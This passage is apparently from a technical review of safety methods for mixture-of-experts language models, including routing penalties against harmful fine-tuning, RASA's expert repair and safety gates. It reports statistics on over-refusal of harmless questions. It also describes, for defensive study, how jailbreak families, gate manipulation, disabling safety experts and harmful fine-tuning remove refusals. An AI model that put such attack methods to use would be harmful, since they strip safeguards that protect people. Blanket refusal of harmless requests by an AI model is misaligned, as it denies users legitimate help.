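Keeping unsafe experts also poses a security risk, because anyone who has the model's files can change the gate so that one unsafe expert writes the whole answer. The added danger may be small for Mistral-7B, which already answers most harmful questions. The study doesn't measure how much more harmful detail the experts supply. If a model lacked harmful knowledge, adding unsafe experts would give it that knowledge in a form that is easy to isolate.

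### Collecting dangerous knowledge in order to delete it

A developer could also gather dangerous knowledge in one module and then remove that module. To do this, the developer has to control where the network stores the knowledge as it learns. Deleting the adapters in SafeMoE-LoRAExpert would not work, because the frozen weights of the original Mistral-7B would remain, and they already contain harmful knowledge.

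*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to do this. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The computer calculates a gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the change to a weight θ in region *r* of the network is

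$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \alpha_r(z) \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where η is the learning rate, *L* is the error and $\alpha_r(z)$ is the mask for training example *z*. The mask is usually 1 or 0. For a text about growing dangerous viruses, the developer could set it to 1 in the removable module and 0 everywhere else. If a weight outside the module has a gradient of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, ordinary training would change it by −0.04, but the mask leaves it as it was. The mask blocks only learning, and the whole network still runs on the text.

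If the separation works, deleting the module protects even a model that anyone can download, because there is no gate left to manipulate. It also avoids judging each request, but someone has to judge the training data instead. If a classifier misses 5% of 10,000 dangerous documents, 500 of them train the part of the network that remains. Deleting the module also removes it for every user, including vaccine researchers. A developer who keeps a second version for them has to decide who gets which version, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their verified-access programmes.

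### When the gate is wrong

MoGU and MidPO compute each gate weight in the same way:

$$g = \sigma\big((xUV + b_1)Z + b_2\big)$$

The matrices *U*, *V* and *Z* and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned. The matrices are multiplied with no other function in between, so they reduce to a single list of weights, one for each number in *x*. This makes the gate a linear probe, like the one that screens Claude's conversations, except that its score mixes experts instead of escalating a request. SafeMoE-LoRAExpert also scores its adapters with one multiplication by a learned matrix.

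Du and colleagues chose a gate partly because separate classifiers often flag harmless requests. In their tests, one such classifier also missed harmful ones. It lowered the success rate of AdvBench attacks on the open model Falcon-7B from 55.9% to zero, but the rate for 200 harmful instructions from another collection stayed at 23.5%, the same as without the classifier. MoGU's gate makes the decision inside the model, but it may also miss unfamiliar harmful instructions because it learned to recognize them from 300 AdvBench examples.

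When the gate fails to recognise a harmful request, the consequences depend on what it does by default. In MidPO, part of the training loss pushes the helpfulness expert's weight towards 1 and the safety expert's towards 0 on every example, unless the preference data outweighs it. The helpfulness expert will therefore probably handle most of the response to a harmful request that the gate misses. In MoGU, the gate favours an expert trained to comply with harmful instructions when it misses a harmful request, and one trained to refuse harmless instructions when it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

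Ordinary token routers can replace one expert with another when the wording changes slightly. MoGU and MidPO avoid this because both experts run whenever their gates are active, so a slight change in wording only shifts the experts' weights slightly. SafeMoE-LoRAExpert keeps only the top two adapters, so it has a hard cutoff for every token at every layer.

Like ordinary token routers, these gates have no single threshold an operator could adjust. An operator could make MidPO more cautious by multiplying all its safety weights by a constant, but would have to test how that affects harmless requests. The main experiments on MidPO, MoTE and SafeMoE-LoRAExpert compare average scores on different sets of prompts. They don't measure how often translating a prompt or giving it a longer introduction changes the experts' weights and turns a safe answer into a harmful one.

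## SafeMoE-Fine-tuning: keeping harmful requests on their original route

Developers often fine-tune an open MoE model on their own examples, which can unintentionally weaken its refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even training on ordinary, harmless instruction sets such as Alpaca could have this effect. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the effect also depends on which harmless examples the developer picks. Screening the training data for harmful content can't fully solve the problem, because the data may contain none.

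A few hundred harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can undo most of a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues trained OLMoE on 5,000 examples of summarising conversations, mixed with 500 harmful questions and answers. This raised the share of unsafe answers to a public set of harmful requests from 0% to 62%. In tests of newer models reported in *SEAL*, 300 harmful examples raised the success rate of attacks from 5.8% to 53.2% on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 20.7% to 77.8% on GLM-4.7-Flash.

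The remedy, SafeMoE-Fine-tuning, changes the developer's own training so that harmful requests keep going to roughly the same experts as before. It adds no experts and is unrelated to SafeMoE-LoRAExpert.

### Routing drift

*Routing drift* occurs when further training changes which experts process a given kind of input. Kim and colleagues start from the SAFEx finding that disabling a few experts weakens refusals. They argue that fine-tuning has a similar effect because it sends harmful requests to other experts. To measure the drift, they compare the original and fine-tuned models' routing weights at the last token of a harmful instruction, just before the answer begins.

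They tracked this measure while training OLMoE, Qwen1.5's MoE model and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, once on harmless Alpaca data and once on data with harmful examples mixed in. Drift and unsafe answers rose together in both cases, with strong and statistically significant correlations, and both rose further with the mixed data.

But these correlations are weak evidence that drift causes the loss of safety. Drift and unsafe answers both increase as training continues, so almost anything else that training gradually changes would also correlate with unsafe answers. The researchers also measured drift only on harmful instructions, so the results don't show whether the routing of harmless ones changed just as much.

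In their conference slides, *SafeMoE*, Kim, Song and colleagues describe a more direct test. They gave a fine-tuned model the original model's routing weights, and it produced fewer unsafe answers. This suggests that routing causes at least part of the problem. However, the slides show the result only as a chart and don't report whether the model could still do its new task. If the old routing no longer suits the rest of the network, all kinds of answers might get worse, and a garbled answer is less likely to count as unsafe.

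In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only small adapters in the attention layers and kept the router and the experts frozen. The routing still drifted because the attention layers passed different vectors to the router.

### The penalty

SafeMoE-Fine-tuning measures drift with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

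Here $p_i$ is the weight that the original model's router gives expert *i*, and $q_i$ is the weight after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if the two sets of weights are identical. It becomes large when an expert that had a large weight in the original model has a very small one after fine-tuning.

Suppose that the original router gives experts A, B and C weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that fine-tuning changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

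$$0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.109 - 0.086 + 0 = 0.023$$

If A and B instead swap weights, so the new weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.208, about nine times as large.

The router can pick different experts even when the divergence is small. If the original weights are 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.38, 0.40 and 0.22, the divergence is only 0.001, but a router that picks one expert per token now picks B instead of A. In the first example it would still pick A, although the divergence was over 20 times as large. The penalty makes swaps less likely, but it offers the least protection when two experts have nearly equal scores.

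The full penalty averages the divergence over a set $D_h$ of harmful instructions and over the model's layers *L*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_h}\, \mathbb{E}_{l \in L}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r^{(l)}(x \mid w_0)}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r^{(l)}(x \mid w)}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

The original model has weights $w_0$, and the model in training has weights *w*. The router's raw scores in layer *l* are $r^{(l)}$. The temperature τ sets how much the penalty concentrates on the top experts. In the first example, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the original weights into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and raise the divergence from 0.023 to 0.082.

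Calculating this penalty at every training step would be slow, so the method alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Before fine-tuning, the developer runs the original model on 100 harmful instructions and stores its routing weights.
2. The model trains on the developer's data in the ordinary way, by default for one full pass through the data.
3. The model then trains on the 100 harmful instructions to reduce the penalty. This step needs no example answers, because the stored routing weights are the target.
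4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

Training makes three passes through the data and applies the penalty only about three times. On OLMoE, the penalty added 17 seconds to an 809-second training run, or about 2%.

### Results on smaller models

Kim and colleagues compared their method with four others that were not designed for MoE models. SafeInstr adds examples of safe answers to the training data. SaLoRA starts the adapters from weights chosen to preserve safety. After fine-tuning, Antidote removes parameters that contribute to harmful answers, and SafeDelta keeps only some of the resulting changes.

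The table gives each model's harmfulness score, which is the percentage of requests in JailbreakBench (the public set of harmful requests) for which Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, flagged the model's answer as unsafe. The developer's task was either summarising conversations or writing SQL database queries. Each training set included 500 harmful examples.

| Method | OLMoE, summaries | OLMoE, SQL | Qwen1.5, summaries | Qwen1.5, SQL | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, SQL |
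|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62 | 64 | 49 | 37 | 70 | 72 |
| SafeInstr | 46 | 41 | 11 | 8 | 25 | 21 |
| SaLoRA | 24 | 40 | 28 | 33 | 66 | 74 |
| Antidote | 40 | 44 | 18 | 29 | 70 | 62 |
| SafeDelta | 13 | 33 | 22 | 30 | 47 | 72 |
| SafeMoE-Fine-tuning | 5 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

SafeMoE-Fine-tuning had the lowest score in every column. The paper's main result is that OLMoE's score fell from 62 to 5 on summaries. On SQL, the same model still gave unsafe answers to 17% of requests, up from none before fine-tuning.

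These scores are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 test requests. At that sample size, a score of 5 has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 11, so small gaps between methods may be due to chance, but most of the gaps here are large. Results were similar on HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, where OLMoE's score fell from 79.7 to 6.3 and DeepSeek's from 83.0 to 3.3. For Qwen1.5, SafeInstr came close to SafeMoE, scoring 13.3 compared with 10.0.

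The models still learned their tasks. OLMoE's summarization score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference version, rose from 31.8 to 49.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 48.9 with the penalty. The largest loss in any column was one percentage point, but Kim and colleagues had decided in advance to keep the loss within 1% and chose the lowest temperature that did so. The finding is therefore how much safety they could get within that limit.

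The tests don't cover over-refusal. A model can summarise conversations perfectly and still refuse to explain which cleaners are dangerous to mix. Training with the penalty did more than preserve the original routing on harmful instructions. It gave even more weight to the experts that the original router favoured most. Kim and colleagues suggest that this explains why Qwen1.5 scored slightly better than the original. If those experts promote refusals, the extra weight could also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

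### gpt-oss, Llama 4 and other large models

Kim and colleagues also tested five larger models, up to the 141-billion-parameter Mixtral 8x22B. In these tests, the training data consisted solely of 500 harmful examples. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers to 570 questions from a corrected version of the MMLU test.

| Model | Harmfulness, original | Harmfulness, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmfulness, with penalty | MMLU, original | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, with penalty |
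|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 84 | 7 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 67 | 4 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 | 83 | 2 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 79 | 3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 78 | 8 | 78.9 | 66.5 | 78.4 |

The effect is large in all five models, despite their different designs. Llama 4 Scout, for example, routes each token to only one of 16 experts, alongside a shared expert.

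This test is easier than the first in one respect, because the data contains no legitimate task, so a defence that undid the fine-tuning would score almost perfectly. The test shows that the penalty can withstand concentrated harmful data, but not that these models could learn something useful at the same time. Kim and colleagues also didn't run the four competing methods on the larger models.

### Whether routing is what the penalty protects

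The penalty clearly works in these tests, but not necessarily because it preserves routing. The router was frozen in the main experiments, so training could restore the original routing only by changing the attention adapters until the router received vectors more like the original ones. The experts receive the same vectors, so the penalty may be restoring the model's whole internal representation of a harmful request, with the routing weights mainly a convenient way to measure it. A useful control would penalise changes in those vectors directly.

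Freezing the experts also made the test easier for a method that controls only routing, because an expert that received its usual input would produce its usual output. In one experiment, the researchers trained all the weights of OLMoE on summaries. Harmfulness fell from 58 to 2, so the penalty can also work when the experts change. However, this was only one model and task, and other work suggests that stable routing isn't always enough. *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a small number of experts can remove refusals while the routing stays largely the same.

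The upper layers seem to matter most. Drift in OLMoE was much larger there, and applying the penalty only to the upper half of the layers worked about as well as applying it to all layers. This fits the idea that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones only after the middle layers, but it is consistent with either explanation of why the penalty works.

### How safe the original routes were

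The penalty treats the original model's routing as correct. Keeping that routing should help preserve the model's refusals, but the penalty does not discourage it from answering harmful requests that it already answered. Apart from the slight overshoot, the method therefore cannot make the model safer than it was originally.

The original models look very safe in Kim and colleagues' tests, with harmfulness scores between 0 and 7, but other results are less favourable. Qwen1.5's MoE model gave unsafe answers to 3% of requests in Kim and colleagues' test. *SEAL* reports that, before any further training, the same model complied with 27.5% of a different set of harmful requests and 66.4% of jailbreaks. DeepSeekMoE-16B, an older DeepSeek model, complied with 61.3% and 70.1%. The two studies used different requests and graders, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, perfectly preserving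 either model's routing would probably preserve a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

Liang, Wang and colleagues object in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) that stable routing can leave unsafe experts uncorrected. They report that their method, which retrains such experts, generalises better across jailbreaks.

### Which requests and which developers it covers

The penalty acts directly on only 100 harmful instructions, and its effect may not extend to others. It did extend to JailbreakBench and HEx-PHI, whose requests come from different collections, but both consist mainly of direct requests. Kim and colleagues didn't test translated requests, long documents with a harmful question at the end, or conversations that gradually turn harmful. Fine-tuning might barely change the routing of a plain English request but greatly change the routing of the same request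 in Yoruba, and the penalty would not reflect that difference.

A developer can include such variants in the set of instructions. In the tests, more instructions improved safety, and the added training time grew roughly in proportion to their number. At the rate measured for OLMoE, 100 instructions in each of ten languages would lengthen training by about 21%. The original model would also have to refuse the requests in all ten languages, because the penalty would preserve any failures to refuse.

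The penalty works only if whoever runs the training chooses to apply it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can apply it to every job, and a customer who uploads harmful data can't switch it off. The experiments don't test whether a customer who knows about the penalty could design data to get around it. Well-meaning developers who download a model can also apply the penalty with little overhead, but anyone who downloads the model to remove its refusals can leave it out.

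## RASA: repairing experts instead of steering around them

RASA (routing-aware safety alignment), Liang and colleagues' method, is meant to fix the jailbreaks that still work after SafeMoE-Fine-tuning. It retrains the experts that become more active when a jailbreak succeeds. The researchers argue that ordinary safety training can leave these experts largely unchanged and route jailbreak prompts to other experts instead.

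### The alignment shortcut

When safety training uses *full fine-tuning*, which lets every weight change, an MoE model can learn to refuse a jailbreak in two ways. Suppose one expert in a layer, A, makes a refusal more likely, and another, B, makes compliance more likely. On one jailbreak, the router scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.2, so B processes it and the model complies. Training can change B until its output favours a refusal. Or it can raise A's score by a little over 0.2, so that A processes the jailbreak instead.

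Both changes lower the training loss, and the resulting models give the same answers to the training prompts. But the second change leaves B unchanged, so a new phrasing that the router sends to B will still get a harmful answer. Liang and colleagues call this the *alignment shortcut*. It would be hard to notice because the model would look nearly perfect when tested on the same jailbreaks.

### Restoring the original routing

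If full fine-tuning relies on the shortcut, restoring a fine-tuned model's old routing should make it unsafe again. Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used at every layer while it processed jailbreak prompts. They then forced the retrained models to use the same experts on those prompts and let them generate answers freely.

The jailbreaks came from three families, called FlipAttack, DeepInception and Persuasion. The table gives *harmlessness*, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini graded as harmless.

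| Jailbreak family | Original model | Full fine-tuning, own routing | Full fine-tuning, original routing | RASA, own routing | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the old routing, full fine-tuning kept 27% to 49% of its improvement over the original model, while RASA kept 89% to 96%. On Mixtral, full fine-tuning also lost about 0.4. This is good evidence that the safety of these fully fine-tuned models depends on their new routing.

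It is weaker evidence that training sent jailbreaks to experts that already favoured refusals, because full fine-tuning changes the router and the experts together, and the experts on the new route may have learned to refuse during the same training. Two other results in the paper suggest that they did. After full fine-tuning, the experts that jailbreaks had favoured were still picked 82% to 85% as often as before, so the router had not diverted most of the traffic away from them. The researchers also trained only the router, to move jailbreaks towards the route of refused prompts. This should have worked if the experts on that route could already produce refusals by themselves, but OLMoE's harmlessness fell to 0.18 on FlipAttack and 0.08 on DeepInception, lower than before any training.

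The fully fine-tuned models were also badly damaged, which limits what the test can show about ordinary safety training. Their scores match those in another comparison in the paper, so they are probably the same models. In that comparison, the OLMoE version trained on DeepInception refused every harmless question in XSTest and solved about 1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 62% for the original model. The other two versions refused nearly three-quarters of the XSTest questions.

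These models seem to have learned to refuse almost anything. Developers normally also train on harmless prompts with useful answers, which discourages blanket refusal. The restoration test would be more convincing on a model trained that way. Without results from such a model, it's unclear how often commercial safety training produces the shortcut.

### How RASA finds and retrains experts

RASA trains the experts and the router in separate phases, so that neither phase can lower its loss by changing the other part:

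1. The developer pairs a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that gets an answer.
2. RASA compares how often the router picks each expert on the two groups of prompts, and selects the experts whose activity rises most on the jailbreaks.
3. With the router and all other experts frozen, training teaches the selected experts to produce refusals, worded in varied ways.
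4. With all the experts frozen, training changes only the router, so that its average choices on jailbreaks move towards its average choices on the refused prompts.

Training repeats these steps for three rounds. The comparison in step 2 uses a quantity that Liang and colleagues call the adversarial activation discrepancy. For expert *e* in layer *l*, it is the difference between two frequencies:

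$$\Delta_{l,e} = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}} H_{l,e}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in \mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{anchor}}} H_{l,e}(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the set of successful jailbreaks and $\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$ is the set of refused prompts. $H_{l,e}(x)$ is 1 if the router picks the expert for input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't.

In this example, a layer's router picks two of four experts for each prompt in ten pairs. The table shows how often it picks each expert.

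| Expert | Refused prompts | Successful jailbreaks | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +0.5 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| D | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.3, RASA would retrain only B, which it calls a *safety-critical expert*. *SAFEx* uses the same term for experts like A, which refusals seem to depend on. So the two methods can label opposite experts in the same layer as safety-critical.

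Step 3 prevents the shortcut because a frozen router can't learn to send the jailbreak to A. Routing can still shift a little in later layers, because the retrained experts output different vectors. Step 4 then makes jailbreaks more likely to take the route on which the model already refuses, but only on average. If all the refused prompts split evenly between two experts, one jailbreak sent wholly to the first and another sent wholly to the second would together match that average, though neither would follow the usual route.

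Most of RASA's safety gain comes from training the experts. Without the router phase, OLMoE's harmlessness score on the attack family used in training stayed at 1.00 for FlipAttack and fell to 0.90 for DeepInception and 0.88 for Persuasion. Removing the router phase also doubled over-refusal after FlipAttack training, from 12% to 24%, so this phase seems to limit side effects in some cases.

The process is fast. For OLMoE, finding the experts took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, and each round of training took about 4 minutes on four H100s. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, finding the experts took about an hour and a half, and each round took 9 minutes. A quarter to a half of the available jailbreak examples was usually enough.

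RASA depends on the original model refusing the plain version of each request. It would have few refusals to imitate in a model that answers most harmful requests, such as the Mistral-7B used in SafeMoE-LoRAExpert.

### Undoing and transplanting the repair

To test whether the selected experts account for the improvement, Liang and colleagues restored those experts' original weights in a RASA-trained OLMoE. Harmlessness fell from 1.00 to 0.31, but only to 0.92 when they restored the same number of randomly chosen experts instead. They also copied the retrained experts into the original model without changing its router, which raised harmlessness from 0.10 to 0.74.

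The transplant shows that the improvement lies mostly in the experts, which alone supplied 0.64 of the total gain of 0.90. The comparison with random experts is less informative because RASA had never trained most of them, so restoring their original weights changed nothing. Any set of experts would pass this test if the researchers had trained only that set.

Liang and colleagues also trained random experts from the start, which is a better control. The random versions of OLMoE became just as harmless as the RASA versions on the jailbreak family used in training, but they refused 34% to 93% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 12% to 24% for RASA. RASA's choice of experts therefore matters a good deal for keeping the model useful, but OLMoE can learn to refuse a known jailbreak by training almost any experts.

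Liang and colleagues interpret this result as further evidence of the shortcut, because they think changing arbitrary experts works mainly by disturbing the routing. But a model that refuses 93% of harmless questions would also refuse most jailbreaks whatever its routing. To support their interpretation, they would need to repeat the restoration test on the randomly trained models, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

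The researchers also checked the selection with integrated gradients, a slower method that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. Of the 128 experts it ranked highest, about 94 to 102 were also on RASA's list, whereas chance would give about 16. Repairing either set gave nearly the same harmlessness. The discrepancy formula seems to be a reasonable substitute for integrated gradients and needs about one-fortieth of the computation.

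### Experts for harm or for wording

It is less clear what the selected experts do. A jailbreak differs from the plain request in wording and format as well as in success, and the discrepancy formula counts all these differences together. Zhang and colleagues had found that routing depends heavily on subject and wording, so some "safety-critical" experts may simply process the unusual text in a particular jailbreak.

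The location of the selected experts supports this suspicion. OLMoE has 16 MoE layers with 64 experts each. Over the course of training on one jailbreak family, RASA selected between 234 and 265 different experts, and 86% to 96% of them were in the four lowest layers. Those layers contain only 256 experts, so RASA must have retrained at least about 200 of them. It selected none in the top ten layers.

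This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of repairing 10–15% of the experts in each layer. It also differs from the finding in SafeMoE-Fine-tuning that the upper half of OLMoE's layers mattered most. The lowest layers are closest to the text, and Liang and colleagues say routing there depends most strongly on the input.

Chance probably also affects the selection, because RASA picks its experts anew for each small batch of prompts. When the researchers averaged the discrepancies over all batches before ranking, the top 128 experts were spread almost evenly over the 16 layers. The experts in the lowest layers therefore had large discrepancies in individual batches, but these partly cancelled out when averaged. *SAFEx* reduces the effect of chance with its resampling step.

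Comparing successful and failed attempts from the same jailbreak family would help. The two groups would share a format, so an expert that was more active on the successful attempts would be a better candidate for repair.

### Training on one jailbreak family at a time

Liang and colleagues claim strong generalisation across attacks, meaning that repairing a model against one family of jailbreaks also protects it from others. Their main results mostly contradict this. The table shows harmlessness on each jailbreak family and the share of harmless XSTest questions refused. "Qwen" is Qwen3-30B-A3B.

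| Version | OLMoE: FlipAttack | OLMoE: DeepInception | OLMoE: Persuasion | OLMoE: over-refusal | Qwen: FlipAttack | Qwen: DeepInception | Qwen: Persuasion | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| RASA, FlipAttack only | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| RASA, DeepInception only | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
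| RASA, Persuasion only | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| RASA, all three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

All six versions trained on a single attack family scored perfectly on that family. Of their twelve scores on families they weren't trained on, only two rose by more than 0.10 over the original model's, and six fell below it. After training on FlipAttack alone, OLMoE gave a harmless answer to every FlipAttack prompt but to only 18% of DeepInception prompts. This inconsistency is severe because a request is equally dangerous under either disguise.

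Only the mixed training, which included examples of all three families, protects against all three. Liang and colleagues also tested OLMoE on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that RASA had not trained on, disguised with the same three families. The mixed version scored 0.99, 0.97 and 0.87 for harmlessness, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the original model. Transfer between families was also better on StrongReject. For example, training on Persuasion raised harmlessness on FlipAttack from 0.22 to 0.55. RASA therefore generalises well to new requests in a familiar disguise, but unreliably to new disguises.

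The researchers could have tested the mixed version on a fourth family. Their appendix lists five other jailbreak methods, and three of the single-turn ones succeeded against the original Qwen between 70% and 85% of the time. The paper has no results for the repaired models against those three.

Liang and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to overlap in the experts that different jailbreak families activate. Any two of the three families shared about 61 to 70 of their top 128 experts, far more than the 16 expected by chance. But this estimate assumes that all experts are equally likely to rank in the top 128. Some experts are probably more sensitive than others to any unusual prompt, and these would appear on every list even if the jailbreaks had nothing harmful in common.

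A model that had learned to recognise a format would show this pattern of perfect scores and poor transfer. Every jailbreak used in training contained a harmful request, so the model could have scored perfectly by refusing everything in that format. It could then refuse a FlipAttack prompt that asked for a poem. XSTest wouldn't detect this, because its questions are in ordinary English. A developer could test for it by putting harmless requests into the same three jailbreak formats.

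### The effect on harmless questions

Qwen originally refused 5% of XSTest's harmless questions. After RASA it refused between 9% and 24%, compared with 50% to 97% after full fine-tuning. Some of this large difference reflects how poor the fully fine-tuned models were.

A developer who wanted protection against all three families would have to choose the mixed version, which has the highest rate of refusing harmless questions. That rate rose from 5% to 24%. On OLMoE, the increase was smaller, from 17% to 24%. The paper's abstract describes over-refusal as "substantially reduced", which is true only in comparison with full fine-tuning.

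RASA largely preserved the models' other abilities. Most scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, stayed within 0.04 of the original. A few rose by more. For example, the mixed Qwen version's MMLU score rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Liang and colleagues don't claim that RASA made the models more capable, since its training data contained nothing that would teach general knowledge.

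### Adaptive attackers and longer conversations

An attacker who knows about RASA might look for a prompt that avoids the repaired experts. The researchers built an automated attack that does this using full access to the model's weights. It succeeded on 85% of attempts against the original OLMoE, 60% after full fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This test is more demanding than the fixed jailbreaks, and the result supports the idea that RASA leaves fewer unsafe routes open. However, it covers only one attack on one model, and attackers who know a defence usually get better at evading it with practice.

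Results on longer conversations were weaker. Liang and colleagues ran RASA on successful cases from MHJ, a collection of conversations in which people got past a model's refusals over several turns, and tested it on others. Harmlessness rose from 0.18 to 0.68 for OLMoE and from 0.06 to 0.76 for Qwen. These gains come from training on the same kind of conversation, so they don't show that the single-turn repair also works on multi-turn conversations.

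X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the model's replies, is a better test of that. The original OLMoE never gave a harmless result against it, and the ordinary version of RASA raised harmlessness only to 0.20. Another version was trained on X-Teaming conversations and compares expert activity over the whole conversation up to the last turn. It reached 0.45 to 0.55, so about half the attacks still succeeded.

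The last turn matters because each earlier message may be harmless on its own. Training the model to refuse those messages would mostly make it refuse ordinary users. The modified version therefore repairs experts and adjusts routing only at the last turn, when the conversation as a whole becomes harmful, and its over-refusal rate rose only from 17% to 19%. Liang and colleagues don't know whether the remaining attacks avoid the repaired experts or use experts that the training failed to repair.

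These scores depend on how strict the grader is. GPT-4o-mini graded the main results, and the researchers regraded the mixed version of OLMoE with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmlessness fell from 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98 to 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93. The two graders mostly agree, but the difference between a 0–2% and a 4–7% failure rate matters a lot to an attacker who can try again.

### Comparison with SafeMoE-Fine-tuning

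Liang and colleagues ran SafeMoE-Fine-tuning on the same three jailbreak families. It raised harmlessness by only 0.04 to 0.08 over the original models, to 0.53, 0.18 and 0.30 on OLMoE and 0.12, 0.08 and 0.13 on Qwen. It also raised Qwen's over-refusal to 23%, almost as high as with the mixed version of RASA.

Kim and colleagues designed SafeMoE-Fine-tuning to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning data, not from jailbreaks, so these results don't mean that it fails at its intended task. The original Qwen gave harmless answers to only 4% of FlipAttack prompts, so a method that preserved its behaviour perfectly would also score 4%.

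Liang and colleagues don't report how harmful fine-tuning data would affect a model repaired with RASA. A developer could use both methods, repairing the experts with RASA and then applying the routing penalty whenever a customer fine-tunes the model. The penalty would preserve the repaired model's routing, but a customer who could change the expert weights might still undo the repair.

The other method in the comparison, from *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026), needs no training. It also finds experts by comparing paired inputs, then switches them on or off while the model runs. The paper reports safety gains of up to 20% across six models, but the method's gains against these three jailbreak families were never above 0.04. Switching off an expert that jailbreaks disproportionately activate doesn't train the remaining experts to refuse, and neither did changing only the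 router.

### Models with shared experts

The RASA experiments used three models, OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B, none of which has shared experts. *SEAL* lists many recent open models that do, including DeepSeek V2 to V4, Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7-Flash, Kimi K2, Llama 4 Scout's family and Gemma 4. Liang and colleagues also lacked the computing power to test models as large as DeepSeek-V3. RASA's results may therefore not apply to many of the models developers now release.

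*SEAL*'s main objection to repairing routed experts is that the repair affects only the tokens the router sends to them, a limit that shared experts don't have. For their main comparison of the two approaches, the researchers used preference training on Qwen1.5's MoE model, rewarding a safe answer over an unsafe answer to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

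| Experts trained | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 66.4 |
| Three top-ranked routed experts | 22.2 | 66.0 |
| Ten top-ranked routed experts | 18.8 | 63.7 |
| Shared experts | 13.1 | 56.5 |
| Shared experts and three routed experts | 8.2 | 61.8 |

In *SEAL*, training ten routed experts used four to five times as many trainable weights as training the shared ones and achieved less. The paper describes its routed-expert training as following RASA, but it ranks experts by a different measure and trains on general safety data instead of refusals to specific jailbreaks, so it isn't a replication. These differences may explain why the training had little effect on jailbreaks, while RASA scored nearly perfectly on the jailbreak families it had trained on.

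Training the shared experts can also make some attacks more successful. On Qwen3.5, whose shared expert is small, it lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests, but raised the rate from 5.9% to 13.2% when attackers also disabled safety-related parts of the routed experts. Developers who strengthen one group of experts therefore have to retest the others. Sun and colleagues try to reduce dependence on any one group by spreading safety over more of the routed experts.

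## MESA: spreading safety over more experts

RASA retrains the experts that successful jailbreaks disproportionately activate. MESA (MoE Safety Alignment), which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses a different weakness, which is that refusals depend on a few experts. It trains a larger group of experts to give safe answers and trains the router to use them. This is hard to do without damaging those experts' existing abilities, such as mathematics or programming.

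### Whether safety is concentrated

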